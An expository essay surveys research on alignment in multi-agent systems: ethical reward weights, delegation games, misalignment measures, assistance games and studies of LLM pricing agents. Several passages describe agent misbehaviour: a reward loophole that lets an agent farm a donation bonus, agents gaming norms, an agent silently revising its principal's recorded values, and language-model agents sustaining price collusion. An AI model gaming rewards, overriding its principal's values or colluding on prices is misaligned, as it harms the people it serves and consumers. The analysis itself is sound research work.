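A Nash equilibrium requires that no player can gain by deviating alone, but a value-norm equilibrium does not, and each kind can exist without the other. Two players who resent a fine of 4 for defecting will still cooperate, which is a Nash equilibrium even though their values conflict with the norm. If instead both players believe in cooperating and an unenforced rule requires it, their values agree with the norm. But this is not a Nash equilibrium, because each can earn 3 more by defecting, and may do so.

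One could add a test of deviation by treating the organisation and the actors as players. In equilibrium, the organisation could not choose better norms given the actors' values, and no actor would want to change its values given the norms. But an actor would need a standard for comparing new values with its current ones. It would usually have little reason to change if it judged by its current values, though it would usually be glad of the change if it judged by the new ones.

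Value-norm equilibrium does refer to human values, since principals are people or organisations of people. But it covers only the values of the society's members, so the petrol stations that keep their prices high together could be in perfect value-norm equilibrium.

### Adjusting people to fit the rules

The most obvious objection is that a society can reach agreement by changing its members' values to fit bad norms. Suppose a warehouse requires ten-hour shifts, and its workers think eight hours is right. Every month, the company moves the rule 10% of the way towards the workers' view, while the workers get used to long shifts and move their view 30% of the way towards the rule. The gap shrinks by 40% a month, and the two sides converge on nine and a half hours because the workers move three times as far as the company. A measure of misalignment would then read zero, as it would if the company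 had adopted eight-hour shifts.

The same example shows why speed matters. If each side moved all the way to the other's position every month, they would swap places and never agree.

Ajmeri and colleagues are aware of the danger. They say that value reflection should not undermine autonomy and pluralism, that people should be able to audit it, and that measures of misalignment should take minority values into account. They accept that near-equilibrium can be enough, without perfect agreement, and that "rebellion and disobedience may be desirable". Actors may break a norm, they say, if they can justify doing so. They also propose that actors deliberately test norms by breaking them in low-risk ways that promote a value, so that the organisation can learn from the violations.

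These remarks help, but they do not determine who should give way. The lung patient's values conflict with those of colleagues who do not wear masks, and it would be perverse to ask the patient to care less about breathing. Recording how far each side has moved, as well as how far apart they are, would be a partial safeguard. In the warehouse, the record would show that the company had moved half an hour and the workers an hour and a half.

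Pairing principals with agents adds another risk. Ajmeri and colleagues propose giving actors a module that triggers reflection when they repeatedly fail to find behaviour that satisfies both their values and the norms. It would consult the principal "when necessary". If the agent revised its record of the principal's values without asking, the measured conflict would disappear, but the principal would still object to the norm and the agent would be acting on values the principal does not hold.

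## Setting rewards so that the equilibrium is ethical

Fines and taxes work on agents whose motives the designer cannot change. But some agents are programs that learn by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, a method called *reinforcement learning*. The designer of such a program can add a reward for ethical behaviour. The review *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024) found that many systems combine an ethical reward with ordinary ones such as profit or efficiency.

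The added reward has to be large enough to affect behaviour, but if it is too large, the agents may neglect the task they were built for. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (2021) proposed a way to design rewards that guarantees a single agent learns to behave ethically. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2023) extended the approach to several agents that learn at the same time.

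### Ethical policies and ethical equilibria

Their setting is a *Markov game*. At each step, every agent sees the state and chooses an action, and the actions together determine the rewards and the next state, sometimes with an element of chance. A *policy* is a strategy that specifies what an agent does in each state, so it depends on past play only through the current state. An agent's *return* is its expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

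Each agent receives three rewards:

- The individual reward, R₀, is for the agent's own task.
- The normative reward, R_N, is a penalty for breaking a moral requirement, and is otherwise zero.
- The evaluative reward, R_E, is a bonus for praiseworthy actions, such as rescuing someone from drowning, and is otherwise zero.

The last two add up to the ethical reward, which depends only on the state and the agent's own action. Every agent gets the same amount for the same action, and no action receives both a penalty and a bonus.

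Let V₀, V_N and V_E be the corresponding returns. Given what the others do, an agent's policy is *ethical* if no other policy would give the agent a higher V_N or a higher V_E. An ethical policy is *best-ethical* if no other ethical policy would give the agent a higher V₀, the return from its own task.

An *ethical equilibrium* is a joint policy (one policy for each agent) in which every agent's policy is ethical given the others'. In a *best-ethical equilibrium*, every policy is best-ethical.

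If each agent's degree of alignment is V_N + V_E, every ethical equilibrium is an alignment equilibrium, because no agent can raise either part by changing its policy alone. But an ethical equilibrium also requires a single policy to maximise both parts, and sometimes none can. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) describes a delivery robot that has to cross a narrow bridge with people on it, while others may have fallen into the river. If the robot can reach a drowning person only by pushing someone else off the bridge, it can avoid the penalty for pushing or earn the bonus for the rescue, but not both. No ethical policy then exists by the definition above, so the method has no target policy in the kind of case where people most want guidance.

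### The weight and the guarantee

The designer gives each agent the combined reward

R₀ + w(R_N + R_E),

with the same weight w for everyone. A policy is *dominant* if it is a best reply to anything the others might do. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues look for the smallest w at which some best-ethical equilibrium consists of dominant policies. This is a stricter target than a Nash equilibrium, and they chose it because an agent with a dominant policy can learn it without considering what the others will do.

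Their main theorem applies to games with finitely many states and actions. If each agent's policy in a joint policy is best-ethical whatever the others do, then some weight makes that joint policy a dominant equilibrium.

The reason is simple if the agents do not randomise. An agent that abandons its ethical policy gains G in individual return and loses L in ethical return, so it does not benefit overall once w is at least G/L. There are only finitely many such changes, so one of these ratios is the largest, and no agent benefits from any of the changes if w is at least that large.

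In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 6, 9, 3 and 0, suppose cooperating earns an ethical reward of 1, which is given weight w. This has the same effect on the players' choices as subtracting w from the payoff for defecting, so cooperation is dominant once w reaches 3.

To calculate the weight in larger games, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues split the game into problems with one learner each:

1. Fix the other agents' policies arbitrarily, and find each agent's best-ethical policy with an algorithm that puts ethical reward ahead of individual reward. The arbitrary choice does no harm, because the theorem already assumes a policy that is best-ethical against anything.
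2. Let the others follow these ethical policies, and find the smallest weight that makes each agent's own ethical policy its best reply.
3. Give everyone the largest of these weights.

The procedure tests each agent only against other agents that already behave ethically. It therefore also requires that any weight that makes the ethical joint policy a Nash equilibrium makes it dominant. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues have in mind situations like a child drowning in a shallow pond, where one rescuer is enough. In such cases, an agent needs the strongest incentive when the others are already behaving ethically.

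Many games fail this condition. If the payoff for mutual defection rises from 3 to 5, defecting gains 3 against a cooperator but 5 against a defector. The procedure returns a weight of 3. Even at a weight of 4, mutual defection is an equilibrium, because each defector gets 5 and would get 4 by switching to cooperation. The theorem still holds, since cooperation is dominant at any weight above 5, but the procedure stops before reaching such a weight.

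### Rewarding equality instead of cooperation

Rewarding cooperation assumes that the designer already knows which action is right. It might seem safer to reward the outcome the designer cares about. Return to the original payoffs, and suppose that in each round both players receive w if they end the round equal and lose w if they do not:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 6 + w, 6 + w | −w, 9 − w |
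| **A defects** | 9 − w, −w | 3 + w, 3 + w |

Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if 6 + w ≥ 9 − w, or w ≥ 1.5, which is half the weight needed when the reward is for cooperating. But these payoffs rescale the earlier mix of equality and personal gain, so mutual defection is again an equilibrium at every weight. Raising the weight increases what a player loses by deviating alone from either equilibrium.

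The theorem does not cover this reward, which depends on both players' actions. No single policy could be ethical against every move the other player might make, since equality requires matching that move.

So a weight of 1.5 ensures that a good equilibrium exists, which is much less than ensuring that the players reach it. Suppose B cooperates with probability q. A's expected reward is higher from cooperating only if

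q > ½ + 3/(4w).

At w = 3, B has to cooperate more than 75% of the time, and at w = 10, more than 57.5%. The threshold stays above 50% at every weight.

This is a problem for learning agents, which usually begin by trying actions at random. Against a partner who cooperates half the time, A earns 3 on average by cooperating and 6 by defecting. The weight doesn't affect either figure, because the bonus and the penalty cancel out. Both agents will therefore tend to drift towards defection from the start, and the more one defects, the more reason the other has to defect. A designer could avoid this by training the agents to cooperate before letting them learn together, but then much of the cooperation would come from the initial training rather than from the rewards.

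Even when there is only one equilibrium, agents that learn separately may never settle on it, because each agent's best policy can change as the others learn. A dominant policy avoids this problem because it stays best throughout. Training can still fail for ordinary reasons, such as stopping too soon or never exploring some states.

### Experiments with moral rewards in social dilemmas

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi compared several moral rewards in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Their agents learn while playing repeated two-player games, including the prisoner's dilemma. A selfish agent learns from its payoffs, while a moral agent learns from a moral reward instead. With the payoffs used here, four of these rewards have the following consequences when both players receive the same one:

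| Type of reward | What it depends on | Is mutual defection an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | The sum of the two payoffs | No |
| Deontological | A penalty for defecting against a partner who has just cooperated | Yes |
| Equality | How close the two payoffs are | Yes |
| Kindness | A bonus for cooperating | No |

The deontological reward permits mutual defection because neither player has just cooperated, so neither breaks the rule by defecting. The utilitarian and kindness rewards exclude it by making cooperation the best reply to whatever the other player does.

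That solution lets a selfish partner exploit the agent. An agent for which cooperation is dominant will keep cooperating with a partner who always defects, and will get 0 each round while the partner gets 9. An agent that values equality would defect in response. A designer therefore has to choose between a reward that guarantees cooperation among similar agents and one that protects an agent from exploitation by different ones.

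This choice matters because designers rarely control every agent. *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) points out that even a fully ethical agent would have to work with others that may have different ethical preferences or none. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues present their approach as resilient to agents with their own preferences and learning algorithms, because it changes the incentives rather than the agents. But the calculation uses each agent's individual reward. If an agent in the prisoner's dilemma cares twice as much about its payoffs as the designer thinks, it gains 6 by defecting, and a weight just above 3 will not deter it from defecting.

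Language models can also learn from moral rewards. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2025), Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi fine-tuned a language model on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, using deontological and utilitarian rewards. They found that this training could make a model unlearn a selfish strategy, and some of the moral strategies it learned carried over to other simple games. The carry-over is encouraging, but in all these games the agent picks from a short list of moves with known payoffs, which is very different from a task where it has to notice for itself that somebody could get hurt.

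### Apples and a donation box

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues tested their method on a version of the Gathering Game, in which agents collect apples. Two agents move around a grid of 12 cells, and apples grow on three of them. Each agent needs 10 apples to survive. If both step onto the same apple, Agent 2 always gets it. The agents can also put apples into a donation box or take them out. The rewards are meant to represent beneficence, the value of acting for the benefit of others:

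| Reward | Event | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | A step with fewer than 10 apples | −1 |
| Individual | Gathering an apple | +1 |
| Individual | Donating an apple | −1 |
| Normative | Taking from the box with 10 or more apples | −1 |
| Evaluative | Donating with more than 10 apples, if the box has room | +0.7 |

When the box holds up to five apples, the procedure gives a weight of 2.6 for Agent 1 and 1.6 for Agent 2, so both agents get the larger value, 2.6. The weight is 2.2 when the box holds one apple and 1.9 when it holds up to 15. Donating reduces an agent's immediate reward by 1 and adds 0.7w, so the net effect is positive once w exceeds about 1.43. The calculated weights are higher, probably because an agent that spends a step donating cannot use that step to gather.

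The agents learned separately but at the same time, over 60,000 games of 1,500 steps. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues then ran 50 test games of 400 steps for each version. The average numbers of apples at the end were:

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Box | Both survive | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ethical reward | 8.5 | 34.5 | 0 | 40% | 0.60 |
| Box holds 1 | 15.5 | 27.5 | 1.0 | 100% | 0.28 |
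| Box holds 5 | 15.1 | 21.4 | 5.0 | 100% | 0.18 |
| Box holds 15 | 12.4 | 14.6 | 14.9 | 100% | 0.08 |

They use a version of the Gini index that runs from 0 to 1 for two agents, twice the scale Montes and Sierra used.

The ethical reward helps the weaker agent, which nearly doubles its apples when the box is small. A bigger box makes the agents more equal but leaves both with fewer apples. With the largest box, more than a third of the apples sit unused at the end, because the agents earn their bonus for filling the box whether or not anybody needs the apples. A bigger box doesn't improve survival either, since both agents already survive every time with the smallest one.

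### Does the guarantee cover this game?

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues argue informally that their theorem applies here. They say the best-ethical policy is the same whatever the other agent does: gather as many apples as possible, donate any surplus while the box has room, and never take from the box while holding 10 apples or more. They illustrate this independence with the payoffs for a state with no apples nearby.

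The argument fails when apples are nearby. If both agents stand on the same cell next to two apples, Agent 1 should go for whichever apple Agent 2 leaves, because Agent 1 loses any contest. No single move is best against both of Agent 2's options, so Agent 1 has no dominant policy. The test games are good evidence that the rewards worked, but the theorem does not explain why.

There is also a loophole in the rewards themselves. An agent with at least 10 apples can take one from the box and put it straight back. It loses 1 for taking the apple and earns the donation bonus one step later, when rewards count for 80% as much. With a bonus of 0.7, this trick has an ethical return of

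−1 + 0.8 × 0.7 = −0.44,

so it does not pay. But Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues state that the size of the bonus is unimportant, and that 2.34 would lead to exactly the same ethical equilibria. At 2.34, the trick returns

−1 + 0.8 × 2.34 ≈ 0.87.

If the weight is large enough, an agent facing a full box would then do best by moving the same apple in and out for the rest of the game.

The claim rests on a theorem that rescaling the normative or the evaluative reward does not change the ethical equilibria. That theorem is about policies that maximise both rewards at once, and this game has none because of the loophole. Once the box is full, an agent that breaks the rule can collect more bonuses than one that respects it. The experiment avoided the problem only because the penalty happened to be larger than the bonus.

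The designer could close the loophole by putting norms strictly ahead of bonuses, or by paying a bonus only for apples gathered from the ground, but the loophole is hard to notice in time. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) studies a related problem, *norm avoidance*, in which agents game the norms instead of behaving as the designer intended.

### Where the ethical reward comes from

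*Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) divides value alignment into two steps: formalising moral values, and designing an environment in which the agent learns to follow them. The work on several agents concerns the second step and assumes that the ethical reward it is given contains all the necessary ethical knowledge. If that reward is wrong, the method will reliably produce the wrong behaviour. For example, if the reward gives the two petrol stations a bonus for "cooperating", a high enough weight on it will make fixing prices a dominant strategy.

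Getting the reward right is hard partly because people disagree about ethics. Dargasz notes that no ethical theory is widely accepted, and that attaching numbers to the outcomes of actions tends to favour consequentialism. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests training separate policies for virtue, overall benefit and explicit rules, with an "orchestrator" that selects or blends them to suit the situation. This avoids committing to one theory, but then requires a way to weigh the policies against each other.

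*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* extends the weighted approach to several ranked values. The method can make an agent respect a ranking, but the designer still has to choose it. In the paper's example, an autonomous vehicle has three values: safety, comfort and achievement (the vehicle's own goal). It learns different behaviour depending on how the designer ranks them.

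### Ethical on average

A return is an average over everything that might happen, so it can obscure rare disasters. An agent that breaks a rule once in each of ten games has the same average number of violations as one that breaks it ten times in one game and never in the other nine.

In *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) tested how much this matters for a single agent in Craftax, a survival game. They created three dilemmas in which the unethical action earns more points, such as killing harmless animals for food when the agent could grow plants instead. They then compared four training methods. The first adds a weighted ethical reward, as above. The second adjusts the penalty during training to keep the average number of violations within a budget. The third applies the budget to each game separately,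 so that points stop counting once the agent exceeds it. The fourth uses fixed penalties, and some versions of it end the game after too many violations.

Judged by average points and average violations, the four methods were indistinguishable. Singh and colleagues then compared agents with similar average points in the worst 10% of their games. With a budget of one violation per game, the agents averaged:

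| Training method | Violations per game in the worst 10% |
|---|---|
| Each game judged separately | 1.04 |
| Penalty adjusted to an average budget | 1.14 |
| Weighted ethical reward | 2.20 |

The figures come from simulated games with only three training runs per setting, but the gap between the weighted reward and the other two is far larger than the reported uncertainty, which is at most 0.20.

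The result does not contradict the theorem of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues. If an agent can avoid all violations, an ethical policy has a normative return of zero. Penalties are never positive, so under that policy the probability of a penalty in any game is zero. This protection depends on the agent learning the policy exactly. When violations are sometimes unavoidable, or training ends slightly short of the optimum, a weighted reward no longer distinguishes many small lapses from a few terrible games.

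## Alignment with a principal and alignment between agents: delegation games

Setting rewards so that every agent behaves ethically requires a designer who controls all the rewards, and often there isn't one. For example, a buyer's program may negotiate with a seller's, and the buyer and the seller want different things.

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) models delegation with two sets of payoffs. A *delegation game* has several principals, each with one agent, and only the agents act. Each combination of the agents' strategies gives agent i a payoff uᵢ and its principal a payoff Uᵢ. The agents play according to their own payoffs, while the quality of the outcome is measured by the principals' payoffs.

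In one example, two self-driving cars each choose between the autobahn and a beachfront road. Either road is worse if both cars take it.

| | Car 2 takes the autobahn | Car 2 takes the beachfront |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1 takes the autobahn** | cars 3, 3; passengers 2, 3 | cars 6, 2; passengers 3, 3 |
| **Car 1 takes the beachfront** | cars 2, 6; passengers 4, 6 | cars 0, 0; passengers 3, 0 |

Each car does best by taking the autobahn, whichever road the other takes, so both take it and the passengers get 2 and 3. They would have got 4 and 6 if car 1 had taken the scenic road, as its passenger would have preferred. Sourbut and colleagues call this a failure of *control*, because an agent did not act as its principal wished. A failure of *cooperation* occurs when the agents do badly together, even if each acts as its principal wishes.

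### Good service with a bad result, and agreement with a worse one

Suppose two people each send an agent to play a prisoner's dilemma, and each agent wants exactly what its principal wants. Each principal gets 6 if both agents cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one agent defects, its principal gets 9 and the other principal gets 0. Both agents defect, so each principal gets 3 instead of 6. Yet neither principal can fault their own agent, because defecting was a best reply to what the other agent did.

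If each principal's payoff in a delegation game is a degree of alignment with some value, and each agent has adopted its principal's payoff as its own, the game's Nash equilibria are the alignment equilibria defined by Montes and Sierra. Their definition therefore assumes perfect control but does not ensure that the agents cooperate.

Agents can also cooperate perfectly with each other and still fail their principals. Suppose two colleagues have their scheduling assistants find a time to meet. The assistants' developer rewarded them for finishing quickly, and 7 a.m. on Monday is quicker to settle than Wednesday afternoon, so both propose Monday. But the colleagues would rather not meet at all than meet at 7 a.m. They would have been better off if the assistants had proposed different days and so failed to arrange a meeting.

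| | 2 proposes Monday | 2 proposes Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| **1 proposes Monday** | assistants 4, 4; principals 1, 1 | assistants 0, 0; principals 2, 2 |
| **1 proposes Wednesday** | assistants 0, 0; principals 2, 2 | assistants 2, 2; principals 5, 5 |

The assistants have identical preferences and settle on Monday. This outcome is an equilibrium and is Pareto optimal by the assistants' payoffs, but it is the worst in the table for both principals. Less capable assistants that each proposed a day at random would have served the principals better, getting them 2.5 on average.

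### Four measures

Sourbut and colleagues measure alignment and capability separately, for each agent with its principal and for the agents together.

Since rescaling payoffs or adding a constant leaves preferences unchanged, they normalise payoff functions before comparing them. In their simulations, they subtract the average payoff over all outcomes, ū, and divide by the length of what remains:

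v = (u − ū)/m, where m = ‖u − ū‖.

Here ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of x over all outcomes. The theory also allows some other ways of centring and measuring length. If Vᵢ and vᵢ are the normalised payoffs of principal i and agent i, their *individual alignment* is

IAᵢ = 1 − ½‖Vᵢ − vᵢ‖.

This measure is 1 when principal and agent have the same preferences and 0 when they have opposite ones. It equals 1 − √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two payoffs across outcomes, so unrelated preferences (ρ = 0) score about 0.29. The scheduling assistants score 0.26, slightly lower than unrelated preferences would.

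An agent's *individual capability*, ICᵢ, is the share of its attainable payoff that it achieves, given what the others do:

ICᵢ = (payoff − worst available payoff)/(best available payoff − worst available payoff).

An agent that plays a best reply scores 1.

*Collective alignment* compares each agent with an imaginary one that cares only about the agents' total payoff. The imaginary agent's payoffs are

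μ = Σ(uᵢ − ūᵢ)/Σmᵢ,

and the agents' collective alignment is

CA = 1 − Σ(mᵢ/Σmⱼ)‖μ − vᵢ‖.

The measure is 1 when all the agents, like the assistants, have the same preferences, and 0 when one player's gain is always the other's loss. The prisoner's dilemma scores 0.05 because the two outcomes that favor one player over the other, (9, 0) and (0, 9), are the furthest apart.

For *collective capability*, let w be the agents' average payoff, w₀ its lowest value in any Nash equilibrium, and w_max its highest possible value. For agents with perfect individual capability,

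CC = (w − w₀)/(w_max − w₀).

In the prisoner's dilemma, this measure is 0 if both agents defect, ½ if only one does and 1 if both cooperate. It does not depend on whether the agents cooperate through promises, communication or institutions. For less capable agents, the scale starts at w_ε, the lowest average payoff across profiles in which each agent comes as close to a best reply as its individual capability implies.

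The two capability measures cannot both describe the same play. A player who cooperates with a cooperator gets 6, the lowest payoff it can get against that opponent, so the formula gives it an individual capability of 0. Yet Sourbut and colleagues allow agents to score 1 on both measures. This makes sense only if individual capability describes how an agent plays when acting alone and collective capability describes what the group achieves together. When they estimate the measures from data, they do assume that an observer sees the agents acting both alone and together.

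Even perfect scores for individual alignment and both kinds of capability don't guarantee the principals the highest average payoff. Suppose agent A counts its payoffs in units one-tenth the size, so that its 6 becomes 60 and its 9 becomes 90. This changes neither its preferences nor its individual alignment. But the agents' total is now 66 if both cooperate and 90 if A alone defects, so agents that maximise their total would give the principals 9 and 0. Sourbut and colleagues prove that, with perfect scores, the outcome is always Pareto optimal for the principals. It also maximises their average payoff if the ratio between principal's and agent's scales is the same for every pair, though someone still has to choose how to compare one person's gain with another's.

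### Nearly identical preferences and one bad equilibrium

Sourbut and colleagues use a game called the Traveller's Dilemma to show that even agents with very similar preferences can completely fail to cooperate.

In the usual version of the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100. Both receive the lower claim, but the player who claimed less gets a bonus of 2 and the other pays a penalty of 2. If both claim 100, each gets 100. But a player who drops to 99 gets 101, so the other would do better to drop to 98, and so on down. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim 2.

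Both players want the lower claim to be as high as possible, and they disagree only about who gets the bonus. By the formula above, their collective alignment is about 0.92. If two agents with these preferences serve their principals perfectly and always play best replies, each principal still gets 2 instead of 100. As the maximum claim rises with the bonus fixed at 2, collective alignment approaches 1 and the loss approaches the whole range of payoffs.

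The measure averages over all outcomes, but an equilibrium depends on what a player gains by changing its own strategy. A disagreement worth a few dollars hardly affects the average, but it causes every step of the undercutting.

### What the principals can lose

Sourbut and colleagues combine the measures in a bound on how far the principals' average payoff, W, falls short of its maximum:

W_max − W ≤ (4K/n) ΣMᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r[(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w_max − w₀)] + R.

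Here n is the number of principals, Mᵢ is the length of principal i's centred payoffs, and K is a constant that equals 1 for the measure of length used here. The number r lies between the smallest and largest of the ratios Mᵢ/mᵢ. The remainder R is zero if those ratios are all equal or if the agents' collective alignment is perfect.

The term with IAᵢ covers agents that want the wrong things, w₀ − w_ε covers individual mistakes, and the term with CC covers poor cooperation. In some games, players get the best outcome for everyone if they all play best replies, but can end up close to the worst if their replies fall slightly short.

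For the two faithful agents in the prisoner's dilemma, only the cooperation term remains, and it equals 6 − 3 = 3, exactly what the principals lose. For the scheduling assistants, only the alignment term remains, and it is about 8.9. The principals' payoffs range from 1 to 5, so the bound doesn't exclude any possible outcome. In that game, the bound becomes informative only when individual alignment exceeds two-thirds.

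A second bound concerns conflict among the principals themselves. If W_ideal is the average they would get if each could have their own favourite outcome, then

W_ideal − W_max ≤ (K/n) ΣMᵢ(1 − CA),

with CA calculated from the principals' payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, W_ideal is 9 and W_max is 6. No agents could close that gap, however good they were.

To check the bounds, Sourbut and colleagues generated random delegation games with about ten outcomes each. They held three of the measures at 0.9 and varied the fourth, with 25 games at each step. The principals' average payoff rose with every measure, and alignment mattered more than capability. They then tried fixing the other measures at values from 0 to 1, in games with up to 1,000 outcomes. They report that the pattern was robust, although the bounds became looser.

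These simulations test the mathematics, not the behaviour of any AI system, because no agent in them makes a decision. The program selects the outcomes consistent with a given level of capability and averages the principals' payoffs over them. The reported robustness is also unlikely to hold at the lowest levels of alignment. If each agent's preferences are the exact opposite of its principal's, on the same scale, the principals' payoffs fall as the agents' payoffs rise.

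Sourbut and colleagues also estimated the measures from samples of play in 100 random games and found alignment far easier to estimate than capability. An observer who knows the payoffs of enough outcomes can compare preferences directly, but judging capability requires knowing what the agents could have achieved.

### Other ways of scoring agreement

One simpler measure for two-player games is the correlation between the players' payoffs, which is 1 if they always want the same thing and −1 if they always want opposite things. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, it is −0.8.

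Another measure compares the players' highest possible total payoff with the total if each got their own favourite outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, these are 12 and 18, a gap of 6. A gap of 0 means that some outcome is best for everyone. In the Traveller's Dilemma, the totals are 200 and 202, so this measure also shows almost perfect agreement, even though the game's equilibrium is bad for both players.

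It is also possible to score what a player does instead of what it wants. Given A's strategy, take the payoff A receives and see where it falls between the worst and the best that B could have given A:

(A's payoff − worst B could give A)/(best B could give A − worst B could give A).

In the prisoner's dilemma, this score equals the probability that B cooperates, whatever A does. B's score toward A can differ from A's score toward B, which is useful when one player always cooperates and the other always defects. But B also gets the maximum score of 1 if it cooperates only to avoid a fine, so we can't tell from the score how B would behave without the fine.

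For larger groups, *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) defines misalignment as the probability that two randomly chosen agents have incompatible goals. Agents can be people or machines, and each has at most one goal in each "problem area". For every pair of goals, someone supplies a number c from 0 (compatible) to 1 (mutually exclusive). The misalignment in an area is the average of c over all pairs of agents. A weighted version multiplies each c by √(wᵢwⱼ), where wᵢ and wⱼ measure how much the two agents care about the area.

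One of their examples has a customer, a shop and the shop's recommender system. When the customer orders groceries, the goals of all three are roughly compatible, and misalignment is 0.09. When the system steers the customer towards household goods on clearance, misalignment is 0.42. The model's most useful feature is that it separates these areas, because a single number for the whole relationship would hide the difference.

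In the prisoner's dilemma, misalignment depends heavily on how the goals are described. It is 1 if each player's goal is to be the lone defector, because those goals are mutually exclusive, and 0 if each player's goal is a payoff of at least 6, because mutual cooperation satisfies both. The model does not represent the fact that each player gains by defecting.

| Measure | Prisoner's dilemma | Full agreement |
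|---|---|---|
| Correlation of payoffs | −0.8 | 1 |
| Collective alignment | 0.05 | 1 |
| Gap between the two totals | 6 | 0 |
| Score for B's conduct towards A | 0 if B defects, 1 if B cooperates | 1 |
| Misalignment (Kierans and colleagues) | 0 or 1, depending on the stated goals | 0 |

None of these measures gives special weight to human interests. In a population of ten people and 990 identical programs whose goal completely conflicts with theirs, only 9,900 of the 499,500 possible pairs consist of a person and a program. Misalignment is therefore about 0.02, and adding more copies of the program would lower it further. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out differences in power. For fairness, they advise giving every agent the same chance of being picked, but this is fair to people only if they make up most of the population.

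Averaging over areas can also hide a serious conflict. In another of their examples, the agents are self-driving cars and pedestrians, and the areas include collisions, red lights and blocked routes. With their weights, a population of half cars and half pedestrians scores only about 0.11 even with complete conflict in all eight areas, because pedestrians care a lot about being hit and little about the other seven.

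### When the machine does not know what people want

All these measures compare known preferences. In an *assistance game*, by contrast, a human and a machine share one payoff function, but only the human knows it, so the machine has to learn it from what the human says and does. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues introduced the idea in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

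Suppose an assistant shares its user's payoff and is 70% sure that the user wants a morning appointment. The right time is worth 5 to the user and the wrong time 0, and answering a question reduces the payoff by 1. Booking the morning without asking is worth 3.5 on average, while asking first is worth 5 − 1 = 4, so the assistant asks. At 90% certainty, booking without asking is worth 4.5, so the assistant does that instead. Nobody has to program it to ask, because its uncertainty about the shared payoff gives it a reason to.

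In the terms of a delegation game, individual alignment is perfect by construction, but the machine lacks information. As in any game with a shared payoff, the best joint plan is an equilibrium, though worse equilibria can also exist, for instance if the human uses a signal in one sense and the machine interprets it in another.

When several humans want different things, they and the machine no longer share one payoff. The machine needs a rule for combining the humans' payoffs, and the rule gives people a reason to mislead it. Say Carla would gain 3 from a morning meeting and David would gain 5 from an afternoon one. The machine asks each for a number up to 10 and chooses the time with the higher number. If both are honest, it picks the afternoon. But neither can do better than to report 10, whatever the other reports. If both report 10 and the machine tosses a coin, their expected total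 gain is 4 instead of 5, and the machine has learned nothing about who cares more.

A better-designed rule can help in some cases, especially if it can charge people for getting their way, but the problem is general. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved this in the 1970s for rules that choose among three or more possible outcomes. Suppose such a rule allows every ranking, can select every outcome and leaves nothing to chance. Then either one person is a dictator, or someone can sometimes get an outcome they prefer by misstating their preferences.

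Giving each person their own machine avoids this difficulty, since each machine can then learn one person's payoff honestly. But the machines still interact, and two assistants perfectly aligned with their users will both defect if those users are in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Price collusion

Agents may cooperate because they want the same things or because each benefits from cooperating. Selfish tit-for-tat players can cooperate throughout a repeated prisoner's dilemma, although their collective alignment within a round is only 0.05. A fine of 4 for defecting also makes selfish players cooperate, and it raises collective alignment to 0.42 without making either player care about the other. An experimenter has to change what happens when an agent stops cooperating to find out why the agents cooperate.

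Pricing is the best-studied case. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), language models set prices for competing sellers. Two agents instructed to value future profits ended up with prices 22% above the single-round Nash equilibrium. The figure was 36% with three agents, 11% with four and 3% with five. Prices were competitive when agents considered only immediate profit, and also in mixed markets, where a language model faced a program using *Q-learning*, a simple method that records how well each action has worked.

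Agents can collude more stably even when their developers aren't trying to make them collude. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents priced more stably after an automatic procedure rewrote their instructions to increase profit. The rewritten instructions included keeping price differences steady, and they also worked in markets the procedure had not used.

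High prices alone do not show what sustains them. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which agents often wrote that they wanted to avoid a price war. When the experimenters implanted such thoughts, prices rose. This suggests that fear of retaliation played a part, though the other agents might not actually have retaliated.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested for retaliation by copying a running market and forcing one agent in the copy to cut its price for one period. They then compared its rival's next price in the copy with that in the original market. A seller maximising only its current profit would match 29% to 44% of the cut, so only a stronger reaction counts as punishment.

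The table shows results for Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, playing against a copy of itself after different kinds of training. Both indices are 0 at the competitive equilibrium. The price index is 1 at the monopoly price, and the profit index is 1 at the profit of a perfect cartel. The last column shows how much the rival cut its price for each unit of the forced cut.

| Training | Price index | Profit index | Rival's response |
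|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.12 | −1.69 | 0.00 |
| Against a copy of itself | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Against a tit-for-tat seller | 1.17 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| Against a seller that undercuts | 1.16 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

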